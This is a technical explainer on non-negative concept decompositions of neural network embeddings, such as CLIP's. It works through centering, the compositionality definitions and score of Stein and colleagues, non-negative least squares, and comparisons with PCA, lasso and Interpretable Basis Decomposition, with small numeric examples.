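# Non-negative concept decompositions of neural network embeddings

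## Embeddings, concept vectors and weighted sums

A non-negative concept decomposition is a way of explaining what a neural network has computed about an input. The network turns a picture or a sentence into a long list of numbers that people can't interpret directly. The decomposition rewrites that list as a weighted sum of other lists, or vectors, each standing for something a person can name, such as "red" or "sphere", with no weight below zero. Researchers want to use such explanations to debug, monitor and control models, but the vectors for individual concepts do not always add up to one that represents their combination. *Towards Compositionality in Concept Learning* (Stein, Naik and colleagues, 2024) is motivated by a case in which a standard method found reasonable vectors for white birds and for small birds, but their sum did not pick out small white birds.

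### Embeddings and CLIP

The list of numbers is the input's embedding, written z. If the list has d numbers, z is a vector in d-dimensional space, and we can picture it as an arrow from the origin, the point where every coordinate is zero. In practice, d is often several hundred.

Many of the examples in this literature come from CLIP, a model that OpenAI described in *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision* (2021). CLIP has two networks, an image encoder and a text encoder, whose outputs lie in one shared space. Training on captioned images turns each image's embedding toward that of its own caption and away from those of the other captions in the batch. The embedding of a dog photo therefore ends up closer in direction to that of "a photo of a dog" than to that of "a photo of a cat". This lets CLIP classify images without further training, by embedding one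 caption per label and picking the label whose caption embedding best matches the image's.

"Best matches" here means the highest cosine similarity, which is the dot product of two vectors divided by the product of their lengths. The dot product is the sum of the products of matching coordinates, so for (1, 2) and (3, 1) it is 1×3 + 2×1 = 5. These vectors have lengths √5 and √10, so their cosine similarity is about 0.71, the cosine of the 45-degree angle between them. A value of 1 means the vectors point in the same direction, 0 means they are at right angles (orthogonal), and −1 means they point in opposite directions. Stretching either vector doesn't change the value. Stein and colleagues define the concept score, which measures how strongly an input expresses a concept, as the cosine similarity between z and the vector that stands for the concept.

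### Why concepts might be directions

The idea that a concept can have a vector comes from work on word embeddings. As *I Predict Therefore I Am* (2025) recounts, Mikolov and colleagues observed in 2013 that the vector for "men" minus the vector for "women" roughly equals "king" minus "queen". Adding one fixed vector therefore changes a word's gender and leaves the rest of its meaning roughly the same. Linear probes provide further evidence. A linear probe multiplies each coordinate of an embedding by a number and adds up the results. The sum is often enough to determine, for example, whether a text is in French.

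Researchers call the general idea the linear representation hypothesis. Yao, Li and Liu (2026), in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action*, argue that it is a family of claims. It can mean that changing a concept moves the embedding by a constant displacement, that a linear formula can predict the concept from the embedding, or that the whole embedding is a sum of concept vectors with coefficients. A decomposition needs the last of these. A successful probe does not establish it, because the probe only has to find a boundary with the red images on one side, wherever on that side they lie.

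Two papers give theoretical reasons to expect more than a boundary. Jiang, Rajendran and colleagues (2024), in *On the Origins of Linear Representations in Large Language Models*, showed in a simplified model of language that next-word prediction and gradient descent (the usual training procedure) together promote linear representations of concepts. Uselis, Dittadi and Oh (2026), in *Compositional Generalization Requires Linear, Orthogonal Representations in Vision Embedding Models*, asked what embeddings must look like for classifiers trained on some combinations of concepts to work on all of them. Six properties with ten values each give a million combinations, too many to learn one by one. But 60 vectors cover them all if every embedding is a sum of six vectors, one for the value of each property. For properties with two values, Uselis and colleagues proved that the embeddings must have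 this additive form, provided the classifiers are linear, come from standard training, and give the same predictions whichever valid training set produced them. These conditions are demanding, and the theorem concerns an ideal generalizer rather than any existing model.

*Do vision models know that three is three?* (Sonthalia, Uselis and Oh, 2026) is the most direct recent test on existing vision models. It covered 46 image encoders and ten changes of concept, such as "two" to "three" or "clean" to "dirty", each in several kinds of image. "Two" and "three", for example, appeared as handwritten digits, raised fingers, rendered spheres and dots. Within one kind of image, the researchers paired each "two" with a similar "three", subtracted the embeddings, and checked whether the differences pointed the same way more often than chance would produce. They did in 99.1% of 2,530 tests. When the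 direction came from one kind of image and the test pairs from another, the figure fell to 52.2% of 13,984 tests. This cross-kind figure ranged from 18.3% for "dry" to "wet" up to 99.3% for "dog" to "horse". It also varied between models. For "two" to "three", CLIP passed all 12 cross-kind tests, while a conventionally supervised vision transformer passed only four.

To pass, the directions only have to align better than chance. In the supervised transformer, the average cosine similarity for handwritten digits was 0.45. The directions are therefore real but noisy, and a vector for "three" computed from digits may not work on a photograph of a hand.

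### Three sources of concept vectors

Stein and colleagues write R(c) for the concept vector of a concept c. No part of the network is labeled "red", so some method is needed to obtain R(red).

The most direct way to get a concept vector is to average embeddings. Stein and colleagues used pictures from CLEVR, a dataset of computer-rendered objects, keeping those with a single object in one of three colors and one of three shapes. They took the mean embedding of all pictures with a red object as R(red), and did the same for the other colors, the shapes and the nine color-shape pairs, giving 15 vectors in all. Averaging works because the red objects differ in their other properties, and those differences average out. The method requires labels, though, and the other properties must be balanced across colors. If most red objects in the dataset were spheres, R(red) would partly represent spheres.

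With CLIP, one can make a concept vector without images by embedding the concept's name. *Interpreting CLIP with Sparse Linear Concept Embeddings (SpLiCE)* (Bhalla, Oesterling and colleagues, 2024) builds a vocabulary this way from the 10,000 most common single words and 5,000 most common two-word phrases in a large set of web image captions. *Concept-Based Abductive and Contrastive Explanations for Behaviors of Vision Models* (2026) instead embeds several captions for a concept, averages the embeddings and scales the result to a standard length. It also fits linear maps between CLIP's space and those of other vision models, so that the text vectors can be used with those models too.

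The embedding of a single word can be a poor guide to what the word contributes in a phrase. For example, "green house" can suggest a greenhouse, which need not be green. In *Linear Spaces of Meanings*, Trager, Perera and colleagues (2023) instead embedded whole phrases and averaged over the contexts, so the vector for "green" came from green bikes and green cars as well as green houses. On a dataset of shoe pictures, classification with these averaged vectors found the right attribute 19.2% of the time, compared with 10.3% for embeddings of captions that named only the attribute. On a second dataset, of everyday objects in various states, accuracy rose only from 19.3% to 21.4%.

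The remaining source is a learned dictionary, a set of vectors that an algorithm chooses so that sums of a few of them reproduce a large number of embeddings. In *Interpreting the Linear Structure of Vision-language Model Embedding Spaces*, Papadimitriou, Su and colleagues (2025) learned dictionaries for four models, including CLIP, from 600,000 embeddings per model. They mainly used sparse autoencoders, small networks that learn the vectors and the coefficients together. Learning a dictionary requires no labels or word list, but the vectors come without names, so someone has to look at the inputs that score highest on each vector and decide what they have in common.

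### Weighted sums and what they leave over

A weighted sum of concept vectors multiplies each vector by a number, its coefficient λ, and adds the results. Every weighted sum of the vectors (1, 0, 0) and (1, 1, 0) has a third coordinate of zero. The set of all weighted sums of some vectors is called their span, which in this case is a plane.

The embedding z = (3, 2, 2) lies off the plane, so no weighted sum equals it. The closest sum is usually found by least squares, which chooses the coefficients that minimize the squared length of the difference between z and the sum. Here those coefficients are 1 and 2. They give the sum (3, 2, 0) and the difference (0, 0, 2), whose squared length is 4. Raising the first coefficient to 2 increases the squared length to 5. The difference that remains is called the residual. At the least-squares solution, it is always orthogonal to every vector in the span,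 which provides a way to check the arithmetic.

Bhalla and colleagues tested a simple version of this on CLIP. They put one picture in the top left of a blank canvas and another in the bottom right, embedded the canvas, and looked for two coefficients that would rebuild its embedding as a weighted sum of the separate pictures' embeddings. For pictures from ImageNet, a standard photo collection, the coefficients averaged 0.48 and 0.45, and the cosine similarity between the rebuilt and true embeddings was 0.76. For captions joined end to end, the similarity was 0.88. They took this as preliminary evidence that CLIP is roughly linear. The evidence is only preliminary because, if the coefficients are the least-squares ones, a similarity of 0.76 leaves a residual about 65% as long as the embedding itself. Some of the agreement may also arise because CLIP's image embeddings already resemble one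 another.

### Centering

*Mind the Gap* (2022) shows that, across various models, the average cosine similarity between pairs of embeddings is well above zero, so the embeddings occupy a narrow cone. The cone appears even in networks with random weights, which rules out shared meaning as the cause. In CLIP, image embeddings occupy one cone and text embeddings another. *The Double-Ellipsoid Geometry of CLIP* (2024) describes the same pattern in terms of averages. The mean image embedding and the mean text embedding both lie far from the origin compared with the spread of the embeddings around them.

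Such an offset can hide important differences between embeddings when they are compared by cosine similarity. For example, the vectors (10, 1) and (10, −1) have a cosine similarity of 0.98, even though their second coordinates have opposite signs. Subtracting their mean, (10, 0), leaves (0, 1) and (0, −1), which have a similarity of −1. Subtracting the mean embedding of a dataset from every embedding in it is called centering. Because CLIP's image and text embeddings lie in separate cones, Bhalla and colleagues subtract one mean from the image embeddings and another from the embeddings of their text concepts, then rescale every vector to length 1.

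Moving the origin by centering the embeddings loses nothing of value. Trager and colleagues point out that the old origin has no special meaning (an empty text is not embedded there), and Yao and colleagues note that shifting the entire space changes raw cosine similarities but not those computed after centering.

Centering also removes an ambiguity. Suppose the embedding of every colored shape were exactly a color vector plus a shape vector. Adding (5, 5) to every color vector and subtracting it from every shape vector would leave every sum unchanged, so the embeddings would not determine the color vectors. Trager and colleagues proved that the vectors become unique once the dataset mean is a separate term and the vectors within each group must sum to zero. They also proved that when real embeddings fit this form only roughly and every combination counts equally, the least-squares best additive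 approximation is the dataset mean plus the centered color mean plus the centered shape mean.

The drawback of centering is that the meaning of a concept vector depends on the dataset. R(red) then describes how red things differ from the dataset's average, so a different dataset gives a different R(red).

### Why red, green and blue sum to zero

Stein and colleagues define an attribute as a group of mutually exclusive concepts about one property. For example, the attribute color contains the concepts red, green and blue. Suppose a dataset has the same number of pictures of each color, and the mean embedding of each color is as follows, in two dimensions for ease of reading.

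| Color | Mean embedding | After subtracting the dataset mean (3, 2) |
|---|---|---|
| Red | (5, 1) | (2, −1) |
| Green | (2, 4) | (−1, 2) |
| Blue | (2, 1) | (−1, −1) |

The last column adds up to (0, 0). This is no accident of the numbers. Because each color accounts for a third of the pictures, the dataset mean μ is the plain average of the three color means:

μ = (mean of red + mean of green + mean of blue) / 3

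Centering subtracts μ from each color mean, so the sum of the three centered vectors is the sum of the color means minus 3μ. By the line above, 3μ is exactly that sum. Hence

R(red) + R(green) + R(blue) = 0

and the same argument works for an attribute with any number of concepts, as long as every input has exactly one of them. Stein and colleagues assume equal numbers of every color-shape pair, which gives the identity for colors and shapes at once. They also divide each coordinate by its standard deviation, which leaves a sum of zero at zero. If the colors are not equally common, a weighted version survives: multiply each centered vector by the number of pictures of that color, and the total is zero.

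The identity follows from arithmetic alone and would hold for an untrained network, so finding it in CLIP's embeddings is not evidence that CLIP represents color in any particular way. It holds for centered means but not for concept vectors in general. Scaling the three vectors in the table to length 1, for example, makes them sum to about (−0.26, −0.26) instead of zero. Text embeddings need not satisfy it either, even after centering, because Bhalla and colleagues subtract the mean of the whole vocabulary, not the mean of the color words. For an attribute with two concepts, the centered means are exact opposites by construction, but they found that CLIP's text embeddings of antonyms are not negatives of each other.

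With centered means, any two of the color vectors determine the third. The red vector is minus the sum of the green and blue vectors, so all three lie in a plane, however many dimensions the embedding has. In general, the vectors for an attribute with n concepts span at most n − 1 dimensions. Three colors and three shapes give six concept vectors, which together span at most four dimensions.

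## Writing an embedding as a sum of the concepts present in the input

Given vectors for red, sphere and other concepts, one can ask whether the embedding of a particular red sphere is a sum of R(red) and R(sphere). Stein and colleagues define exactly what this requires and call the result a concept-based decomposition (their Definition 2.4). Let zᵢ be the embedding of input i, and let C be the set of concepts present in that input, with exactly one concept from each attribute. The concept vectors decompose zᵢ if

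zᵢ = Σ λ(i,c) R(c), with every λ(i,c) > 0,

where the sum runs over the concepts c in C. If color and shape are the only attributes, the sum for a red sphere has two terms, λ(red) R(red) + λ(sphere) R(sphere).

### What each part of the definition requires

The set C contains only concepts that are true of the input. A dictionary may also hold vectors for blue and cube, but the sum for a red sphere can't include them. Stein and colleagues added this restriction to an earlier decomposition by Zhou and colleagues (2018), in which embeddings are also sums of concept vectors. Applying the definition requires knowing C beforehand, usually from labels.

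Taking exactly one concept from each attribute means that every object has exactly one color. This rules out many ordinary pictures, such as a green square next to a blue triangle, which contains two colors and two shapes. Adding all four concepts to C wouldn't help, because a green triangle next to a blue square has the same four. Andreas (2019) pointed out in *Measuring Compositionality in Representation Learning* that addition cannot tell such scenes apart. Stein and colleagues avoid the problem in their tests on rendered shapes by using pictures of single objects. They also acknowledge that some concepts, such as "hot" and "dog" in "hot dog", do not combine by addition.

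The coefficient λ(i,c) depends on both the input i and the concept c. One red sphere may have a coefficient of 0.9 for red and another 0.5, while R(red) is the same for both. The embeddings of red spheres can therefore differ in how much of each concept they contain, but if they differ in any other way, the equality does not hold.

Every coefficient must be strictly positive. A concept present in the input would contribute nothing to the embedding if its coefficient were zero, and the sum would subtract the concept if its coefficient were negative.

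Exact equality is the hardest condition to meet. The positive combinations of two vectors fill only a wedge of a plane, while a CLIP embedding has several hundred dimensions. An image embedding may reflect where the object is and how it is lit, so it will almost never lie exactly on the wedge unless C covers those properties too. For real networks, it is more useful to measure how close the embeddings come to equality.

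### A worked example

Suppose a dataset has two colors and two shapes, with these centered concept vectors:

| Concept | Vector |
|---|---|
| Red | (1, 0) |
| Blue | (−1, 0) |
| Sphere | (0, 1) |
| Cube | (0, −1) |

A picture of a red sphere has the embedding (0.9, 0.6). Only the red vector contributes to the first coordinate and only the sphere vector to the second, so the coefficients must be 0.9 and 0.6. Both are positive and the weighted sum equals the embedding exactly, so the definition holds. More generally, the coefficients are unique whenever no present concept's vector is a weighted sum of the others.

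In this example, each combination of color and shape has its own quadrant of the plane. Red spheres are in the upper right, blue spheres in the upper left, and cubes in the lower half. A point on an axis belongs to no combination, because one of its coefficients would be zero.

Suppose an input labeled "red sphere" has the embedding (−0.2, 0.6). An exact sum would require a coefficient of −0.2 for red, which the definition forbids. If we allow zero, the closest sum uses 0 for red and 0.6 for sphere. That leaves a residual of (−0.2, 0), of length 0.2, so the embedding still doesn't meet the definition. It would decompose exactly as a blue sphere, with coefficients of 0.2 for blue and 0.6 for sphere. The label may be wrong, or the network may have placed a red sphere on the blue side, and we can't tell which from the arithmetic.

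### Vectors for combined concepts

Definition 2.4 concerns the embedding of one input. Stein and colleagues have a companion definition, 2.2, for the vector of a combined concept such as "red sphere". As they explain on their blog, DebugML, they treat a concept as a set of symbols and combine two concepts by taking the union of their sets. Concept vectors are compositional if there are positive weights w₁ and w₂ for which

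R(c₁ ∪ c₂) = w₁R(c₁) + w₂R(c₂).

The formula only makes sense for concepts from different attributes. The union of {red} and {red, sphere} is {red, sphere}, so applying the formula to that pair would force R(red) to be a multiple of the vector for red spheres.

The weights here depend on the pair of concepts, not on the individual input. If each concept vector is a mean embedding, R({red, sphere}) is the average over all red spheres, so the definition is a condition on averages. This condition follows from Definition 2.4 when color and shape are the only attributes. If every red sphere's embedding is a positive combination of R(red) and R(sphere), the average of those embeddings is too, and its weights are the averages of their coefficients.

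A combined concept can satisfy Definition 2.2 even when one of its members fails Definition 2.4. Suppose the dataset's only red spheres are the two inputs above, at (0.9, 0.6) and (−0.2, 0.6). The second fails Definition 2.4, but their average is (0.35, 0.6), which equals 0.35 R(red) + 0.6 R(sphere), so the combined concept satisfies Definition 2.2. Showing that average vectors satisfy Definition 2.2 is therefore weaker evidence than showing that individual embeddings satisfy Definition 2.4.

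### Concept scores of combinations

Stein and colleagues use Definition 2.2 to derive a rule for concept scores, the cosine similarities between an embedding and the concept vectors. In their Lemma 2.3, the score of the combination is the weighted sum of the separate scores:

s(z, c₁ ∪ c₂) = w₁s(z, c₁) + w₂s(z, c₂).

Their proof, however, arrives at different weights. The dot product of z with w₁R(c₁) + w₂R(c₂) does split into two terms with weights w₁ and w₂. But cosine similarity also divides by the length of each concept vector, and the combined vector generally has a different length from its parts. Writing ‖v‖ for the length of v, the last line of the proof gives c₁ the weight

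w₁‖R(c₁)‖ / ‖R(c₁ ∪ c₂)‖,

and c₂ the corresponding weight. These equal w₁ and w₂ if all three vectors have the same length.

In the example, let R({red, sphere}) be (0.9, 0.6), so w₁ = 0.9 and w₂ = 0.6, and suppose an input has the same embedding. Its score for the combination must be 1 because the two vectors are identical. Its separate scores are 0.83 for red and 0.55 for sphere. With the lemma's weights, the weighted sum of these scores is about 1.08, but a cosine cannot exceed 1. Dividing both weights by the combined vector's length, also about 1.08, gives the correct value of 1.

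The error matters little for how Stein and colleagues use the lemma, because they train a linear model to predict a combined concept from the scores of its parts, and that model can learn whatever weights fit. The corrected weights are still positive and the same for every input.

Even with the right weights, a sum of scores only roughly approximates "and", because a high score for one concept can make up for a low score for the other. With the same combined vector, a strongly red cube at (1, −0.1) has a red-sphere score of 0.77, while a faintly red sphere at (0.2, 0.9) has a score of only 0.72.

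Scores also differ from coefficients. The red sphere at (0.9, 0.6) has a score of 0.83 for red but a coefficient of 0.9. Doubling its embedding would double the coefficient but not change the score. A concept's score depends only on the embedding and that concept's vector, whereas its coefficient also depends on which other vectors are in the sum.

### The compositionality score

To measure how far embeddings fall short of exact equality, Stein and colleagues fit each one with its present concepts and average the lengths of the residuals. For a dataset D, their compositionality score is

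min over Λ ≥ 0 of (1/|D|) Σ ‖z − Σ Λ(z,c) R(c)‖.

The outer sum runs over the inputs in D and the inner sum over the concepts present in each input. |D| is the number of inputs, and Λ is the full collection of coefficients. A lower score is better. For a dataset containing only the two red spheres in the example, the residual lengths are 0 and 0.2, so the score is 0.1.

The score allows coefficients of zero, although Definition 2.4 does not, because some inputs would otherwise have no best fit. For the input at (−0.2, 0.6), making the red coefficient smaller always improves the fit, so no strictly positive value is best. As a result, a perfect score doesn't guarantee that the definition is satisfied. For example, a red sphere at (0, 0.6) would have no residual, even though red would contribute nothing to it.

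Lengthening or shortening a concept vector doesn't affect the score, because its coefficients can adjust to compensate. Doubling the length of all of a network's embeddings, however, would double its score without changing how well the concepts combine. A network that gave every picture the same embedding would have a perfect score after centering, since every centered embedding would be zero. The score is therefore suited to comparing sets of concept vectors on the same embeddings, but raw scores from different networks are hard to compare.

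Other measures avoid the problem of scale, though some create another problem. Uselis and colleagues use R², which equals 1 when the embeddings are exact sums of one part per concept. Thomas, Saad and Calvanese Strinati (2026), in *Compositional Semantic Communication for Physical AI*, define combined concepts in nearly the same way as Stein and colleagues but measure compositionality by the average absolute cosine similarity between a representation and its concept vectors. This is a poor test of the definition, because the perfectly decomposed red sphere at (0.9, 0.6) scores only 0.69. Because the absolute value discards the sign, an input labeled red sphere at (−0.9, 0.6) also scores 0.69, even though it lies well on the blue side.

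### Finding the coefficients

Each input has its own coefficients, so computing the score means solving a small non-negative least squares problem for each input. The solution is the set of non-negative coefficients that brings the weighted sum closest to z. Minimizing the residual's length gives the same coefficients as minimizing its squared length.

Replacing negative coefficients from ordinary least squares with zero does not always give the best non-negative fit. It does in the red-sphere example because the two vectors are at right angles. But suppose the present concepts have the vectors a = (4, 0) and b = (1, 1), and the embedding is (1, 2). Ordinary least squares gives coefficients of −0.25 for a and 2 for b. Setting the first to zero leaves the sum (2, 2), which is a distance of 1 from the embedding. Without a, the best coefficient for b is 1.5, which gives (1.5, 1.5), about 0.71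 from the embedding.

The classic solution is the Lawson–Hanson algorithm, which Dessole, Dell'Orto and Marcuzzi (2021), in *The Lawson-Hanson Algorithm with Deviation Maximization*, set out in detail. It builds up the set of vectors in use one at a time:

1. Set every coefficient to zero, so that the residual is z itself.
2. Take the dot product of the residual with each vector not in use. A positive value means that adding a little of that vector would shorten the residual. If no value is positive, stop.
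3. Bring in the vector with the largest value, and run ordinary least squares on the vectors now in use.
4. If all the new coefficients are positive, accept them and return to step 2. Otherwise, move from the old coefficients toward the new ones until one reaches zero, drop its vector, and run least squares again on those that remain. Repeat this step until all the coefficients are positive.

In the example, the dot products with the embedding are 4 for a and 3 for b, so the algorithm adds a first, with a coefficient of 0.25. This leaves a residual of (0, 2), whose dot product with b is 2, so the algorithm adds b as well. Least squares then gives −0.25 for a and 2 for b. The coefficient of a reaches zero halfway from the old coefficients to these, so the algorithm drops a. Least squares on b alone gives 1.5, with a residual of (−0.5, 0.5). The dot product of this residual with a is −2, so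 adding a back would make the fit worse, and the algorithm stops.

The final residual can also be used to check the answer. Dessole and colleagues explain that non-negative coefficients are optimal exactly when the residual is orthogonal to every vector with a positive coefficient and has a dot product of zero or less with every other vector. The algorithm always finds optimal coefficients in a finite number of steps. Each problem is small because only one concept per attribute is present.

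### Where the score comes from

Stein and colleagues credit the compositionality score to Andreas, but they changed it substantially. Andreas's measure, tree reconstruction error, applies when each input's structure is already known as a tree, such as "red" joined with "sphere". The evaluator chooses how to combine vectors and how to measure the distance between them. An optimizer then fits one vector per basic concept, shared by all inputs, so that the combinations are as close as possible to the network's actual representations. The error is the average distance that remains.

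Andreas tested the measure on two-word phrases, adding vectors to combine them and using one minus cosine similarity as the distance. Phrases that people rated as more literal tended to have lower error, although the correlation was modest (−0.34). "Polo shirt" and "research project" had some of the lowest errors, while "lip service" and "nest egg" had some of the highest.

In this additive version, every red sphere gets the same prediction, the red vector plus the sphere vector. Stein and colleagues instead give each input its own non-negative coefficients, so they can fit red spheres at both (0.9, 0.6) and (0.3, 0.8) exactly. They also replace the tree with a plain set of concepts and measure distance by the length of the residual.

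The most important change Stein and colleagues make is to keep whatever concept vectors a method produces and fit only the coefficients, because they want to compare methods for finding concept vectors. A poor score may therefore reflect poor vectors, even if better ones would combine well in the same network. Andreas fits the vectors to the embeddings, so the error measures whether any set of vectors would combine well. *Are Representations Built from the Ground Up?* (2022) had already moved partway toward taking the vectors as given. It took the vectors for a phrase's parts from the language model and fitted the function that combines them.

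Each of these choices leaves something for the fit to adjust, and too much freedom makes the measure meaningless. Andreas proved that if every input has a different structure and the combining function can be anything, some function always gives zero error. Fitting separate coefficients for every input allows much less freedom. For a red sphere, the fit can adjust only two numbers, while the sum has to match several hundred coordinates. But the freedom grows with the number of labeled attributes, since adding a present concept can never make the best fit worse.

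### Presence by label and presence by coefficient

So far, a label or some other outside source has determined which concepts are present in the input. Many other methods start without this information. They fit the embedding using a large dictionary of concepts and treat those with substantial coefficients as present.

*A General Concept-based Decomposition for Vision-Language Embeddings* (Peirone, Pistilli et al., 2026) describes a recent method of this kind, called GRACE. It computes the cosine similarity between an image's embedding and the text embedding of every concept in a vocabulary. A small network then multiplies each similarity by a factor between 0 and 1 that depends on the image, which shrinks the similarities of less relevant concepts toward zero. The softmax function turns the results into positive weights that add up to 1. Training favors weights that concentrate on a few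 concepts, but softmax never gives a weight of exactly zero, so a user has to choose a cutoff above which a concept counts as present.

The concepts present according to the coefficients can differ from those present according to the label. A method free to use all four concept vectors can rebuild the earlier input labeled red sphere, at (−0.2, 0.6), exactly as 0.2 R(blue) + 0.6 R(sphere). The coefficients then indicate blue rather than red, and there is no residual to reveal the mismatch. Using only the labeled concepts, red and sphere, leaves a residual of 0.2, which does reveal it. Testing whether the network represents what is actually in the picture therefore requires the label.

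The coefficients can be more informative about what the network has computed. If a network mistakes a red sphere for a blue one, a fit restricted to red and sphere leaves a residual but doesn't show that blue is the reason. Labels are also rarely complete. If the sphere has stripes that no one labeled, their contribution to the embedding either ends up in the residual or distorts the coefficients for red and sphere.

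## How this differs from a sum over all concepts

A concept-based decomposition of a red sphere's embedding can use only the vectors for red and sphere. Many other methods allow the sum to include every vector in the dictionary, often with positive or negative coefficients. These methods need no labels for the input, and the extra vectors can only bring the sum closer to the embedding, but the sum for a red sphere may then include the vector for blue.

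### Principal components

Principal component analysis (PCA) computes its vectors from the embeddings. It first centers the embeddings, then takes the direction along which they vary most. Each later vector is the direction of greatest variation at right angles to all the earlier ones. Every vector has length 1, and its coefficient for an embedding is its dot product with the centered embedding.

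In PCA, every component can contribute to the sum for every input. PCA centers the embeddings, so each component's coefficients average zero over the dataset, and some must be negative unless all are zero. Each component is therefore an axis with a positive and a negative end. If red objects lie toward the positive end and blue objects toward the negative end, PCA represents a blue object as a negative amount of red.

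For a given number of vectors, PCA has the smallest total squared error of any linear reconstruction. In *A Holistic Approach to Unifying Automatic Concept Extraction and Concept Importance Estimation*, Fel, Boutin and colleagues (2023) compared PCA with two more constrained methods: k-means, which replaces each embedding with the center of its cluster, and non-negative matrix factorization (NMF), which allows no negative numbers in the vectors or the coefficients. On the image classifier ResNet-50, the relative error was 0.54 for PCA, 0.57 for NMF and 0.66 for k-means. But when they repeated the extraction on different subsets of the images, PCA's vectors changed the most, with an instability score of 0.38, against 0.14 for NMF and 0.08 for k-means.

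A decomposition can fit the data well even when its vectors are unstable. Suppose the four combinations of color and shape are equally common, with red spheres at (1, 1), red cubes at (1, −1), blue spheres at (−1, 1) and blue cubes at (−1, −1). Because these points vary equally in every direction, PCA may return the horizontal axis (color) and the vertical axis (shape), or it may return the two diagonals, one from blue cubes to red spheres and the other from blue spheres to red cubes. Both pairs reconstruct every point exactly. *When are Post-hoc Conceptual Explanations Identifiable?* (2022) finds that PCA guarantees recovery of the true components only if they are statistically independent. Color and shape are independent here, but PCA can still miss them because their variances are equal.

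Concepts can be planes or larger subspaces instead of single directions. *Multi-dimensional concept discovery (MCD)* (Vielhaben, Blüecher and Strodthoff, 2023) splits each feature vector into one part per concept subspace, plus a part orthogonal to all of them. The split is unique, and the parts always add up exactly to the original vector because the orthogonal part contains whatever the concept subspaces don't capture. Here too, every concept can contribute to every input.

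### Regression with coefficients of either sign

When the concept vectors are already given, a common way to fit them is lasso regression, which chooses the coefficients w(c) that minimize

‖z − Σ w(c) R(c)‖² + α Σ |w(c)|.

Both sums run over the whole dictionary, and α sets the strength of the penalty on large coefficients. The penalty pushes many coefficients to exactly zero, but it penalizes 0.5 and −0.5 equally. *Decompose the Model* (Kim, Han and colleagues, 2024) fits feature vectors from inside ResNet-50 this way, using cluster centers as concept vectors and eight times as many concepts as channels in each layer.

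Yamaguchi, Nishida and colleagues (2025) applied lasso to CLIP in *Zero-shot Concept Bottleneck Models*. From a bank of about five million phrases, they retrieved the 2,048 whose text embeddings were most similar to each image's embedding, and fitted the image with those. For a photo of a West Highland white terrier, the coefficient largest in absolute value was −0.433, for "maltese dog terrier". The next two, for "beige blanket coat" (0.412) and "white wheaten dog" (0.389), were positive.

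Yamaguchi and colleagues print a concept with a negative coefficient as "NOT maltese dog terrier", but the coefficient is not enough to show that the image's embedding points away from that phrase, or that the network has registered the absence of a Maltese. The phrase was in the regression only because its embedding was among the most similar to the image's. A regression coefficient can be negative even when the concept score is positive. In the earlier example with a = (4, 0) and b = (1, 1), least squares subtracted some of a because b supplied too much of the first coordinate. The negative coefficient for the Maltese may likewise correct for an excess from other dog phrases.

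Another difficulty is that the phrases outnumber the embedding's coordinates. The CLIP model in this experiment produces embeddings of 512 numbers, and the regression fits four times as many coefficients, one per phrase. If the phrase vectors span the space, infinitely many sets of coefficients reconstruct any image embedding exactly. Without the lasso penalty, the regression gave the terrier photo large coefficients on overlapping phrases, including 2.650 for "wheaten terrier mix" and 2.474 for "white wheaten dog", and the photo was classified as the wrong breed. Adding the penalty corrected the classification.

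### Interpretable Basis Decomposition

Stein and colleagues modified an earlier method called Interpretable Basis Decomposition. The abstract of *Interpretable Basis Decomposition for Visual Explanation* (Zhou, Sun and colleagues, 2018) describes decomposing "the neural activations of the input image", but the paper's equations decompose the weight vector that the network's last layer uses for a class.

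Suppose the last layer computes the score of a class, such as "living room", as w · z + b, where z is the image's embedding, w is the weight vector for living rooms and b is a constant. The weight vector is the same for every image. Zhou and colleagues write it as

w = s₁q₁ + … + sₙqₙ + r,

where the q's are concept vectors, the s's are their coefficients and r is the residual. To obtain the concept vectors, they trained a linear classifier for each of 660 objects and parts in Broden, an image collection with pixel-level labels. The weights of each classifier, rescaled to length 1, became the vector for its concept.

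A greedy search picks the concepts for each class. At every step, it tries each candidate alongside the concepts already chosen, refits all the coefficients, and keeps the candidate that leaves the smallest residual. Zhou and colleagues require all the coefficients to be positive because "negations of concepts are not as understandable as positive concepts", and they aim for a small number of concepts. This is a precedent for the positive sign in Stein and colleagues' definition. In later accounts of this method, Li, Phan and colleagues (2025) correctly describe the coefficients as non-negative in *Disentangling Latent Embeddings with Sparse Linear Concept Cones (SLiCC)*, while *Disentangled Explanations of Neural Network Predictions by Finding Relevant Subspaces* (2022) allows any real number.

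Taking the dot product of both sides with an image's embedding splits the class score into contributions:

w · z + b = s₁(q₁ · z) + … + sₙ(qₙ · z) + r · z + b.

The coefficients are positive, but a concept's contribution to the score can still be negative. Suppose the weight vector for some class is (2, 1), which equals 2 red + 1 sphere in the earlier example. For the red sphere at (0.9, 0.6), red contributes 1.8 and sphere contributes 0.6. For a blue sphere at (−0.9, 0.6), red contributes −1.8. Red appears in both explanations because the search selected it for the class, regardless of the image.

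A sum over all concepts can expose errors that a list of present concepts would hide. VGG16 correctly classified one image as a crosswalk, but "airplane" was among the concepts that contributed most to the score. Zhou and colleagues took this as evidence that the network may have been right for the wrong reasons. However, the explanations are far from complete. For scene classification with ResNet-50, the residual, which the concepts don't explain, averaged 65.9%.

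Zhou and colleagues also describe a variant for networks with several layers after the embedding. It replaces the fixed weight vector with the average gradient of the class score. Because this gradient depends on the image, each image gets its own set of concepts. The variant still explains a class score and selects the concepts by fitting.

Stein and colleagues changed the set of permitted concepts, decomposed the embedding instead of the class weights, and used labels instead of the greedy search.

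| Method | What it decomposes | Concepts that may take part | Signs of coefficients |
|---|---|---|---|
| PCA | Embedding | All components | Either |
| Lasso, as in Kim and colleagues | Embedding | Any in the dictionary | Either |
| Zhou and colleagues | Class weight vector | A few, chosen for the class by fit | Positive |
| Stein and colleagues | Embedding | Present concepts, one per attribute | Positive |

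### Many exact sums for one red sphere

The red sphere at (0.9, 0.6) shows why the choice of permitted concepts matters. The concept vectors are again (1, 0) for red, (−1, 0) for blue, (0, 1) for sphere and (0, −1) for cube. If all four may take part with either sign, each of these sums equals the embedding exactly:

| Weighted sum | Residual | Total size of coefficients | Sum of squared coefficients |
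|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 red + 0.6 sphere | 0 | 1.5 | 1.17 |
| −0.9 blue + 0.6 sphere | 0 | 1.5 | 1.17 |
| 0.45 red − 0.45 blue + 0.3 sphere − 0.3 cube | 0 | 1.5 | 0.585 |

All three decompositions have zero reconstruction error and the same lasso penalty, since the absolute values of their coefficients add up to 1.5 each time, so neither measure can be used to choose between them. Preferring fewer concepts rules out the sum with four terms but doesn't settle whether to use red or negative blue. Some least-squares software returns the solution with the smallest sum of squared coefficients, which uses every concept, including the two that are absent.

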